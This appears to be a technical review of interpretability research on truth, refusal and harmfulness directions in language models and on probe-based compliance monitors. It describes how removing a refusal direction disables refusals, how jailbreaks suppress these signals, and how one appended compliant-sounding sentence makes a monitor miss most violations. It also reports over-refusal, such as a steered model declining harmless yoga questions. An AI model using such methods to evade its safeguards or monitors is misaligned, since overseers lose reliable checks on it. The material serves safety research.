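These results come from one model, one layer and one task with a one-word answer. The sparse autoencoder's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original vectors, and the experiment cannot remove anything the autoencoder misses. The loss along a particular probe's direction can be far greater than this whole-vector figure suggests. In a test of the method on a Qwen3-8B probe for cheating in code, the reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Removing features changed the probe's output on the reconstructed vectors but hardly affected it on the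 real ones.

### Directions that decode widely but steer weakly

A whole direction can also be easy to decode but have little effect on the model's answers. Ying and colleagues extracted truth directions that worked across many kinds of statement and others that worked for only one. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. The effects were small: the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The general direction came partly from data on sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more, so the inclusion of sycophancy data may explain the general direction's result better than its generality does.

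In Jayabahu's game, the probe that best identified the true bit had less effect on the answer when used for steering. In a model instructed to deceive rivals, steering at layer 32 along the direction from both ally and rival trials kept the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52% when the bit was 1. Steering along the ally-only direction moved that share between 16% and 93%. This larger effect is unsurprising because the ally-only direction tracks the prescribed answer at the end of the network.

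In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) found a similar split for facts such as "Paris is part of France". They estimated a direction for each parent concept, such as "part of France", and tested whether it identified the right parent from the vector at "Paris". For the causal test, they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether the model gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

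For organisms, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.90 on decoding and 0.65 on steering, while Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 and 0.12. For research topics, decoding scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.69 across four models, but steering success never exceeded 19%. When Sakata and colleagues estimated the mapping between child and parent concepts in one domain and applied it in another, Llama 3.1 8B often kept a fairly high decoding score, but its steering success dropped sharply.

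Random directions of the same size steered Llama 3.1 8B successfully in only 0.14% of cases, so the successes depend on the direction. The failures are harder to interpret, because Qwen3 14B may use the same concepts along directions that the method didn't find, or may use them nonlinearly.

### Why training produces a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) proposes that language models learn a truth direction during pretraining, without truth labels, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. After a false claim, a model can predict the next claim better by relying less on memorised facts.

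The demonstration uses a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward part. Each training sequence contains a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Usually both attributes are correct; otherwise both are random. The model can therefore improve its prediction of the last attribute by using the first pair to infer whether the sequence is correct or random.

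In a simplified version of the model, attention adds a sum of four vectors after it has read a subject *x* and an attribute *y*. With all the coefficients set to one, the sum is

$$-e_x + e_{g^{-1}(y)} + u_{g(x)} - u_y$$

Here *e* is the input vector of a subject, *u* is the output vector of an attribute, *g*(*x*) is the correct attribute for *x*, and *g*⁻¹(*y*) is the subject that *y* belongs to. For "France, Paris", all the terms cancel. For "France, Rome", they leave −*e*(France) + *e*(Italy) + *u*(Paris) − *u*(Rome). A false pair therefore makes the vector longer.

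The model then normalises the vector by dividing it by its length. The parts common to all sequences shrink more after a false pair than after a true one, which makes true and false sequences linearly separable and makes the next prediction more confident after a true pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, no linear separator exists at the first attribute without the normalisation.

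A fuller version with learned embeddings, trained on data in which 99% of sequences were true, memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. The delay makes sense because knowing whether a sequence is true saves at most 0.08 bits per prediction when 99% are true, compared with a full bit when half are.

The evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so they capture denials more than false claims.

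A test on Llama-3-8B is more persuasive. The correct completion of a factual sentence was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering along the truth direction at layer 11 tended to make the correct completion more probable again. This is evidence that the direction plays a role in recalling facts, but not evidence for the cancellation mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues present their small model as only one way such a direction could arise.

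### After a right or wrong answer

To trace the effect of a wrong answer through the layers, *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) gave four models 300 questions, each followed by either the right answer or a wrong one, such as "911" or "999" for an ambulance in the US. In LLaMA-2 13B, the cosine similarity between the final-token vectors for the right and wrong answers fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.49 about a third of the way through the layers, then recovered to 0.94. A probe for right versus wrong answers was most accurate where the similarity was lowest, at 85%, and its accuracy fell to 76% by the last layer.

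Marín subtracted the vector for the question alone to see how each answer changed the vector. The right and wrong answers produced changes of almost equal length but different direction. Much of this difference in direction may be unrelated to truth, because pairs of answers that didn't depend on factual knowledge also diverged, with a similarity of 0.59.

Marín also applied the unembedding matrix at each layer and compared the scores of the right and wrong tokens. The right token's share of their combined probability fell as low as 8% after a wrong answer, which he interprets as active suppression of the truth, but rose to at least 77% after a right answer. In both cases, the later layers gave more probability to the token the model had just read. At this position, the answer is already in the input and the model is predicting what comes next, so the result doesn't show how it would choose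 between the two answers.

The smallest model, Qwen2 1.5B, showed no effect on any measure, although a model with 1.6 billion parameters did show one. Marín suggests that the effect appears only above a certain model size. However, the two vectors in Qwen2 had a similarity above 0.99 at every layer, including the input, where different tokens normally have clearly different vectors, so the tokeniser may have split the answers in a way that made both prompts end in the same token.

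## Refusal: harmfulness and the decision to refuse at different tokens

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal normally occur together. A probe that separates refused harmful requests from accepted harmless ones might detect either, just as a truth probe might detect the answer the prompt asks for. To tell the two apart, researchers have studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They have also steered models on a question where judging a request harmful and refusing it call for different words.

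### One direction for refusal

Much of this research builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found one direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and every template token after the instruction. From these candidate directions, they chose the one that best prevented refusal when removed and caused it when added, while changing little else. Choosing the token and layer by causal effect avoids the mismatch, seen in earlier sections, between what can be decoded and what the model uses.

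Removing the chosen direction throughout the network largely disabled refusal on 100 harmful requests. Adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. We can't tell from that reply whether the direction makes the model refuse or makes it judge the request harmful.

Later work has also questioned whether one direction is enough. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) extracts several category-specific directions at the template tokens and cites a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues in which multiple independent directions control refusal.

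### The end of the request and the end of the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the vectors at the last instruction token, which ends the user's request, and the last template token, which ends the chat template text after it and is the final token of the prompt. Both positions can attend to the entire request, and the template text between them is the same in every prompt, so any difference in what their vectors represent must come from how the model processes the request at each position.

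By the final layer, the choice between words like "Sorry" and "Sure" has to be available at the last template token. At the last instruction token, the decision doesn't help predict the next token, just as the verdict didn't help at "dog" in the library example. Zhao and colleagues chose these two positions after noticing that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacked the template tokens after the request.

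The decision to refuse also seems to depend on information from the template tokens. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) paired harmful requests with harmless ones of equal length in six chat models. In the harmful run, they took the values that attention heads copy from earlier tokens to the last token and replaced them with those from the harmless run. Replacing the template tokens' values in a few heads was enough to move the last token's vector strongly towards compliance, while replacing the request tokens' values had only a small effect.

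So the last token appears to rely on a summary already collected at other template tokens, much as the tokens between the newline and the colon could pass on Gemma's confidence. Leong and colleagues measured compliance in this experiment with a linear probe on the final vector. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy, but the two classes also differed in wording, so the probe is an imperfect proxy for what the model would write.

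### Requests the model handles wrongly

To find out what each position represents, Zhao and colleagues sorted plain requests, without any jailbreak wording, into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmful but accepted, and harmless but refused. The two groups that the model handled correctly served as reference clusters. For a vector *h* from either of the other groups, one can then calculate

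$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where each *μ* is the centre of a reference cluster. A positive score means that the vector is closer to the refused harmful requests. If a position represents harmfulness, accepted harmful requests should score high and refused harmless ones low. If it represents refusal, the scores should be the other way round.

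| Request | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Requests group by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by whether the model refuses them at the last template token. The researchers also tested the other template tokens and the three tokens before them. In results averaged over the middle layers, the last instruction token was the only position where harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused both grouped by harmfulness in every model.

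Vocabulary alone doesn't easily explain this. Harmless requests that a model refuses probably tend to contain alarming words, yet at the last instruction token they were closer to other harmless requests. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges a better counterargument, that the last template token might still represent harmfulness, but the model has misjudged some requests by that point and acts on the mistake. The clusters would look the same whether that token represented harmfulness or the decision to refuse.

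An analysis in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) fits poorly with the right-hand column. Removing a refusal direction at layer 11 reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but along that direction, harmless requests that the model refused overlapped with those it answered. Both results can be right, because Zhao and colleagues compared whole vectors and a single direction leaves out most of the vector. The direction also came from comparing refused harmful requests with answered benign ones, so it may partly represent harmfulness.

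### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues defined a harmfulness direction as the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token, and took the refusal direction from the last template token. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. Adding either direction to a harmless request can still make the model refuse, so ordinary steering can't show that they do different things.

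In the reply-inversion test, the model should answer affirmatively if it judges a request harmful. The researchers present a user's request, such as one to make a cake, followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." They steer the model along one of the directions and check which word it gives.

| User wants to | Without steering | Steering along harmfulness | Adding the refusal direction |
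|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse an ordinary request, but it makes the model answer "Certainly" when asked whether a request is harmful. A direction that only promoted refusal words could not do both. The refusal direction leads the model to answer "No" to the same question, even for the bomb request, so it seems to promote negative words without making the model judge the request more harmful.

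The cake result for the refusal direction is weak evidence by itself, because the model would have answered "No" even without steering. The bomb result is more informative because steering changes the answer.

Zhao and colleagues plot these results as a "refusal rate", which in this test means the rate of "No" answers. A reader of their summary objected that a true refusal would be declining to answer, so steering that mostly produces "No" has failed to cause a refusal. This might undermine the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal. The researchers replied that the prompt restricts the model to two words, and that "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. In their view, it promotes words with the meaning of refusal, and the context determines which ones. They added that without that restriction, the steered model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes gives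 an answer similar to "No".

This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. The last template token may represent how the model's response will begin more than a general decision not to help. The harmfulness direction can also be interpreted more narrowly, since adding it could make the cake request seem to concern something dangerous, and the model would then answer "Certainly" without representing any judgement about this particular request. Neither interpretation involves compliance with a written rule, which depends on what the rule says.

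*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeated the steering test and changed only 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, harmful and harmless requests were about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction, which was nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction (cosine 0.16). But refusal depended specifically on harm in only two of the study's four models. In a third it depended on broader moral content, and in the fourth the result was unclear.

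### Harmfulness without refusal

If the two signals are separate, a model could represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern with some jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get past a model's refusals. Jailbreak prompts generally weakened the refusal signal, but some kinds left the harmfulness signal strong. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests changed the harmfulness signal very little.

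The researchers built a detector, Latent Guard, from the clusters at the last instruction token. On jailbreak prompts that rely on persuasion, it reached 75% accuracy with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. Latent Guard's advantage was smaller or absent on some other kinds of prompt.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to the model's reply. They first measured the similarity between the two prompt directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The similarity peaked around layer 12 and was lowest in layers 20–28, so the directions are more distinct in the late layers than in the middle ones.

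They then averaged the vectors over the first 32 tokens of each reply and computed two more directions. The harmfulness direction for replies is the mean for harmful replies minus the mean for benign ones. The refusal direction for replies is the mean for refusals minus the mean for harmful replies. At layer 12, all four directions were closely aligned. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions still resembled each other, as did the two refusal directions, but the harmfulness directions were nearly orthogonal to the refusal directions.

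Successful jailbreaks fell into three kinds according to their effect on the harmfulness and refusal signals in the prompt. One kind left harmfulness active but weakened refusal, and another weakened both. In the third, the harmfulness signal was negative and the refusal signal was active, yet the model complied. Chua and colleagues present all three as evidence that jailbreaks work by suppressing one or both directions. The third kind is a problem for any account in which a strong refusal signal at the end of the prompt is enough to make the model refuse.

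During the reply, the harmfulness signal returned, strongly for two kinds of jailbreak and moderately for the kind that had weakened both signals. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful. But a harmful reply contains harmful vocabulary, so a direction that separates harmful from benign replies may detect the words the model has just written. The refusal signal also returned, which is odd because harmful replies should score low on a direction defined as refusals minus harmful replies. The researchers plotted each group at the token where its signal peaked, which may have exaggerated both effects.

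They also trained the models to activate the two directions together. For a harmful request, the prompt part of the training loss is

$$L = \max(0, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *p* is the cosine similarity between a vector and a direction. Harmfulness is measured at the last instruction token, and refusal at a template token after the request. The loss is zero only when both similarities reach the margin *m*. For harmless requests, the loss instead penalises positive similarities, and a matching loss applies to the reply. After this training, jailbreaks succeeded about 4.7 times less often on average, and the models refused fewer harmless requests. The training also included examples of explicit refusals, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much coupling the directions contributed.

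### Refusal before written reasoning

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether a chain of thought postpones the decision to refuse in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They let each model reason and answer, used four safety classifiers to label the answer as a refusal or not, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from the final-layer vector at the first token of the chain of thought.

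The probe predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.840–0.948 and a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers) of 0.763–0.878. Probes performed weakly at most positions in the prompt but improved sharply near the end. Some other decisions, such as whether to call a tool, can also be decoded before a model writes any reasoning.

As a text baseline, Ri and colleagues trained a classifier on the first generated word alone, and it performed near chance. The model therefore doesn't reveal its decision through that word. The probe could still be relying on vocabulary in the request, because its vector contains information from the whole prompt and the baseline's input does not. Testing harmful and benign requests separately helps, since the probe can't succeed just by telling the two apart. But some topics or phrasings within each set probably lead to refusal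 more often, and a baseline trained on the request's word counts would show how much these contribute to the probe's accuracy.

The researchers also stopped the reasoning partway and generated several answers from the same point. If *q* is the share that refuse, 4*q*(1 − *q*) measures disagreement, from 0 when all the answers agree to 1 when half refuse. After the first 20% of the reasoning, average disagreement was below 0.2, about the value when 95% of answers agree. Turning reasoning off left the most common outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of requests.

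These results suggest that later reasoning rarely changes the decision, but they don't show that the first token's vector fixes it. Reasoning changed the outcome for up to 30% of prompts, and the early part of the reasoning may account for most of those changes. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) adds causal evidence that the decision depends partly on the written reasoning as well as on the residual stream. Steering a reasoning model away from refusal was less effective when the researchers kept its original chain of thought than when they let the model write a new one. A compliant chain of thought written under steering also influenced the answer after they turned the steering off.

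### Wording and untrained models

Most harmfulness directions come from comparing a set of harmful requests with a set of ordinary ones. The sets also differ in topic, wording and sentence structure, and a difference of means includes all of this. If the sets tend to end in different words, a probe at the last instruction token can partly rely on the token itself, which isn't possible at the last template token.

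In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how much such differences can help a probe. Probes trained on the final-layer vector at the last token exceeded 98% accuracy on test requests from the same collections, and classifiers that used only words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something harmless but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe correctly labelled only 20.6% of one rewritten set as harmless. When the researchers also rephrased the harmless requests, this rose to 96.0%.

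The probe had therefore learned the sentence patterns of the harmful collection. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mainly detect superficial patterns, which is fair for probes trained on such data. The model may still represent harmfulness, since a probe can separate these training examples by sentence patterns without using that representation.

A better test uses safe and unsafe requests that contain the same alarming words. On XSTest, a benchmark built this way, the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) outscored a text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on average in all four model families. They did less well on a benchmark with a different design, where they flagged 59–81% of toxic requests but also 29–42% of benign requests that only sounded harmful. The vectors seem to represent more than vocabulary, but much of what the probes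 detect is how harmful a request sounds.

Olmo 3 7B has checkpoints from throughout its training, so researchers can compare directions from before and after the model learned about harm. Directions that separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions have a very high AUROC even near initialisation. The random network has not learned what is harmful, so these scores must come from differences in the text, as with the quotient in the untrained arithmetic model. Rewording the test requests lowers the early AUROC from about 0.9 to 0.6–0.8 for some categories of harm, but the AUROC stays near its maximum for violence and privacy violations. On matched requests, like Wang and colleagues' pair about a bomb and bread, the AUROC starts near chance and generally rises with training.

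The change over training is clearer in steering experiments. Directions from the earliest checkpoints either make the finished chat model incoherent or don't reliably control its refusals. Directions from checkpoints after about 100,000 training steps begin to have modest, predictable effects, and those from checkpoints after instruction tuning have much stronger ones. Adding a direction can make the model refuse almost everything, while subtracting it lowers the refusal rate only modestly. This asymmetry would make sense if harmfulness is one of several inputs to the decision to refuse.

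## Rule violations: what a compliance probe reads

A request for help building a bomb is harmful under almost any policy, but whether a company has broken a rule depends on the rule. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits how long organisations may keep personal data. If a compliance team turns this into a rule to delete data within ninety days, a company that kept data for four hundred days has violated it, but would have complied with a two-year limit. A probe that detects violations should therefore change its output when the rule changes, while one that only detects that a case sounds like wrongdoing should not. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found the second pattern and named it rule blindness.

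### The Internal Compliance Score

Their probe, the Internal Compliance Score (ICS), is a difference-of-means direction for written rules. The input text gives a rule and then a case, and the researchers take the residual-stream vector *a* at the text's final token. From *n* pairs of complying (+) and violating (−) texts, they compute the average vector of each class at layer *ℓ*, and then a direction and a score:

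$$\hat d_\ell = \frac{\bar a_\ell^{+} - \bar a_\ell^{-}}{\lVert \bar a_\ell^{+} - \bar a_\ell^{-} \rVert}, \qquad \text{ICS}_\ell(x) = a_\ell(x) \cdot \hat d_\ell$$

A higher score means the text looks more compliant. If the monitored model has already processed the text, scoring it takes a single dot product.

Most of the experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 20 regulatory domains, including the GDPR, US health privacy law, cryptocurrency regulation and Reddit's content policy. In each domain, 40% of the pairs served to find the direction, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the decision threshold and 20% for testing. The average AUROC on the test cases was 0.952.

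The 0.952 AUROC comes from the full training share, up to 200 labelled pairs per domain, although Sadhu and colleagues describe the method as needing only ten. With ten pairs used to find the direction, the AUROC was still 0.939, and with two it was 0.888. Choosing the layer and threshold takes additional labels.

### Film reviews as a baseline

| Classifier | Mean AUROC over 20 domains |
|---|---|
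| Small neural network on the same vectors | 0.966 |
| ICS | 0.952 |
| Sentiment direction learned from film reviews | 0.914 |
| Word counts | 0.896 |
| Refusal direction | 0.863 |
| Random directions, with the same choice of layer | 0.714 |

Random directions can score above 0.5 even though the researchers chose the layer on separate data. A random direction usually overlaps slightly with the real difference between the classes, positively in some layers and negatively in others. Choosing the layer that best ranks the validation cases favours a positive overlap, which persists in the test cases because it is real. Using held-out data keeps the layer choice from exploiting chance results in a small test set, but it doesn't remove this advantage. Random directions scored 0.50–0.65 on truth and sentiment tasks under the same procedure, so the baseline has to be measured separately for each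 task.

The sentiment direction is a more troubling comparison. It comes from positive and negative film reviews, without any rules or compliance labels. It was still the strongest simple baseline in 14 of the 20 domains, so violating cases evidently tend to sound negative.

Before running any experiments, Sadhu and colleagues committed to a test of whether ICS adds enough to such baselines. In at least 12 of the 20 domains, ICS had to beat that domain's best baseline by a statistically significant margin. It did so in 11. An earlier count had given 13, but a faulty name filter had dropped the sentiment baseline, and a rounding error had made one borderline domain count as a success.

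The size of the margin, which averaged 0.027, matters more than whether the count is 11 or 12. For the GDPR, ICS scored 0.863 and the best baseline scored 0.862. Some of the nine failures occurred in domains with few test cases or with baselines already near 1, but the GDPR had a full-size test set and plenty of room for improvement.

ICS contains some information that these baselines miss. After the researchers used regression to remove the parts of the score that word content, sentiment, length and entropy could predict, it still had an AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.587 for random directions. The remaining signal is not necessarily a judgement about the rule.

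### Labels in the wording

The cases come from *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of 12,985 rules and 106,009 real cases that a web-search agent helped collect. Each entry originally included an outcome, such as a fine of €725,000 for privacy violations, which reveals the label. Sadhu and colleagues removed this field from every text and refitted the probe. Its AUROC fell only from 0.968 to 0.952. All scores above are for the shortened texts.

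The stated outcome was therefore enough to reveal the label, but there were other clues. Sadhu and colleagues argue that whenever someone chooses a label before writing the text, the label will show in the words they use. An account of a company that regulators have already fined will probably dwell on what went wrong, even if it leaves out the fine.

They looked for similar problems in seven public compliance benchmarks by training word-count classifiers that could not compare the rule with the case.

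| Benchmark | Word counts | ICS | Random directions | Do words give away the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | 0.714 | Yes |
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | 0.576 | Yes |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | 0.871 | 0.673 | Yes |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.708 | Yes |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | 0.549 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | 0.603 | No |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | 0.530 | No |

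The clues that predict the label differ between benchmarks. In SafePyramid, the words of the rule alone predict it with an AUROC above 0.90, while the words of the conversation score exactly 0.5. In AIReg-Bench, human experts assigned the labels, but the writing style of the documents still predicts them, so careful labelling doesn't remove the clues. Word counts predict the label least well on IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows instructions.

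ICS looks best on OmniCompliance, where the label can largely be guessed from the words. It has little or no advantage on the two benchmarks without such strong clues. Its lead on FlexBench is within the margin of error, and on IFEval it did not beat a count of simple formal features in any of seven categories.

### Deleting and replacing the rule

To test whether ICS uses the rule, Sadhu and colleagues changed the rule in every text, kept the original labels and refitted the direction. In the GDPR example, the case about keeping data for four hundred days would appear with the ninety-day rule, no rule, another data protection rule, or a rule from an unrelated domain. To check that the test could detect a loss, they also kept the rule and removed the case.

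| Text | ICS | Domains with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule and case | 0.952 | – |
| Case with no rule | 0.955 | 0 of 20 |
| Case with another rule from the same domain | 0.955 | 0 of 20 |
| Case with a rule from another domain | 0.955 | 0 of 20 |
| Rule with no case | 0.563 | 19 of 20 |

The rule made no measurable difference. In two larger Llama models, deleting it also caused no significant drop in any domain. In two Qwen models, deleting it caused a significant drop in 2 of 20 domains, with an average loss below 0.004. The score for word counts rose from 0.896 to 0.931 without the rule, presumably because the rule had only added irrelevant words.

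Because the researchers refitted the direction each time, the table shows that the case alone is enough to predict these labels. It doesn't show that the original direction ignored the rule when the rule was there. The original probe could have used both the rule and the case, and a refitted probe could then predict the labels just as well from the case alone. To rule this out, the researchers would need to keep the direction fixed while changing the rule.

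In their follow-up, *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another domain, or changed "must" to "must not", and measured how far each text moved along the original direction. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the average movement was 12.8–22.9% of the average size of the score. They interpret this as limited sensitivity to the rule.

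The percentage is hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. If complying cases scored about 10 and violating ones about 8, a 15% movement would be 1.35 points, or about two thirds of the gap between the classes. Comparing the movement with that gap would be more informative. Sadhu and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may encode the rule in other directions, in other layers or at the rule's own tokens.

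The models' stated verdicts show the same pattern as the probe. Deleting the rule changed only 5–8% of them, and accuracy stayed within four points of its original 90–92%. In a small group of cases, 94 to 187 per model, deletion turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Swapping the rule in those cases, instead of deleting it, changed at least 73% of the verdicts. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had selected cases where the verdict depended on having the rule, but it does show that the models sometimes use it. The prompts also cut each rule off at 300 characters, so some may have left out the relevant clause.

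### A decodable topic that doesn't help

Some information about the rule does reach the probed vector. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports that a probe detected whether the rule and the case shared a topic, with a score of 0.90. But moving along the topic direction does not change the ICS, because that direction was orthogonal to the one for compliance.

This makes sense because a rule can be on topic whether or not the case breaks it. If the rule is on topic equally often in both classes, its relevance cancels out of the difference of means, as rudeness did in the earlier two-number example, though another probe can still decode it.

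Topic is also a much cruder property than the content of a rule. A vector could encode that the rule and the case both concern data retention without encoding the ninety-day limit or the result of comparing it with four hundred days. So the 0.90 result shows that some information about the rule reaches the final token, but it doesn't show that the model has compared the rule with the case there.

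Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes on clearly harmful and ordinary requests, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests. Each pair shared a topic and had similar phrasing, but one request sought harmful help and the other was legitimate work. AUROC fell from 0.996–0.999 to 0.701–0.860 across five models. At the original threshold, the probe for a Llama model flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests.

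The harmful request still scored higher than its legitimate partner in 83–93% of pairs, so the probes could detect part of the distinction. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs in three of the models, the new probes recovered the distinction, so the vectors contained the information.

### Reading at the end of the case

ICS works best at one token. Sadhu and colleagues compared several ways of reading the vectors. In a separate test, they reversed the order of the rule and the case.

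| What the probe reads | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Final token, attention output | 0.956 |
| Final token, residual stream (standard ICS) | 0.952 |
| Final token, feed-forward output | 0.951 |
| Average over response tokens | 0.932 |
| Maximum of each entry over tokens | 0.885 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.853 |
| Final token, with the rule after the case | 0.668 |

At the final token, the probe works about as well on the residual stream as on what one part of the layer adds to it. Averaging over all tokens works less well, as expected from the causal mask. In the standard order, the rule comes before the case, so the rule's tokens cannot contain information about the case, and including them dilutes the signal.

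The drop to 0.668 is harder to explain. The last token of the rule can now attend to the entire case and is the first position where the model could have compared the case with the complete rule. Yet ICS does worse there than random directions did in the standard order. Rewording the instructions or using the model's chat template had almost no effect (AUROC 0.947 ± 0.008), so the drop comes from the order rather than a general sensitivity to format.

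The violation signal must still be present somewhere in the network. When the case comes first, the causal mask prevents the rule from affecting the case's tokens. Apart from small template differences, the vector at the end of the case must therefore match the one from the test with no rule, where ICS scored 0.955. The signal should still be readable at that token, and later tokens can attend to it.

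Two explanations remain. Attention may not copy the signal to the end of the rule, because predicting the next word of a rule doesn't require a verdict on the case. Or the signal may be there but hard to find with a difference of means. The rules were cut short, so the texts end on many different words, which could hide the difference between the classes. Sadhu and colleagues favour the explanation that ICS detects the general tone of a violation at the token where the case ends. Their experiment doesn't test whether a different probe could recover the signal from the rule's last token. Adding the same newline after every rule and probing there would remove the variation in the final token, and activation patching could show whether the signal had arrived.

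Tests with added sentences are further evidence that the end of the text strongly influences ICS. When the researchers appended one compliant-sounding sentence, ICS stopped flagging 72.4% of the violations it had caught, while a word-count classifier changed its verdict on only 3.4%. A sentence at the beginning that suggested the opposite verdict barely affected ICS, although the final token can attend to it too.

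The probe also depends on text before the last sentence. A similar addition moved the score by 2.2 at the end of a short case but by only 0.10 at the end of a response of about a thousand tokens. Truncation removed the added text from 19% of the long responses, which is too few to explain the difference. Attention to the rest of the long response probably counteracts the effect of the added text.

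### Transfer between kinds of data

A direction fitted in one of the 20 regulatory domains works almost as well in the others, with an average AUROC of 0.943. The lowest score among the 380 cross-domain pairs was 0.79, and a single direction for all domains scored 0.953. This is consistent with rule blindness, since a direction for health privacy could hardly work on cryptocurrency cases if it encoded the content of health privacy rules.

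The threshold transfers less well than the direction. When Sadhu and colleagues set it to flag 5% of complying cases in one domain, it typically flagged about 7% in another. In the worst 5% of combinations, it flagged more than a quarter. A monitor could therefore reuse the direction but would need a new threshold for each domain.

The researchers also fitted directions on OmniCompliance, on three sets from TRIDENT (a benchmark based on professional codes in finance, law and medicine) and on seven datasets of safe and unsafe text. Directions fitted on all the compliance data averaged only 0.552 on the safety data, and those fitted on all the safety data averaged 0.476 on the compliance data. The researchers conclude that a probe must be calibrated on the kind of data it will monitor.

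Their results for individual datasets suggest a different division. The table averages these results by group and leaves out tests on the same dataset, except for OmniCompliance, which is the only dataset in its group.

| Direction fitted on | Tested on OmniCompliance | Tested on TRIDENT | Tested on safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| TRIDENT | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
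| Safety data | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

OmniCompliance has more in common with the safety data than with TRIDENT, the other compliance benchmark. Directions for unsafe text identify OmniCompliance's regulatory violations about as well as they identify unsafe text in other safety datasets. TRIDENT is the outlier. Its failure of transfer may have more to do with the form of the text than with a difference between compliance and safety, because word counts separate its original texts almost perfectly (0.999), since one class consists of requests and the other of advice.

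### Distance from compliant behaviour

Other monitors use activations without looking for a direction that separates violations from compliance. Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, measure how unusual a vector is compared with vectors from compliant interactions. They estimate the mean *μ* and covariance Σ of the compliant vectors, then compute

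$$y = W(x - \mu), \qquad W^{\top}W = \Sigma^{-1}, \qquad s = \lVert y \rVert$$

The matrix *W* whitens the space, rescaling it so that compliant vectors vary equally in every direction. If they normally vary by 10 units along one axis and by 1 along another, a deviation of 5 units becomes 0.5 on the first axis and stays 5 on the second. A large *s* counts as a violation. The method keeps only the main directions of variation and uses a small set of labelled examples to choose the layer and threshold.

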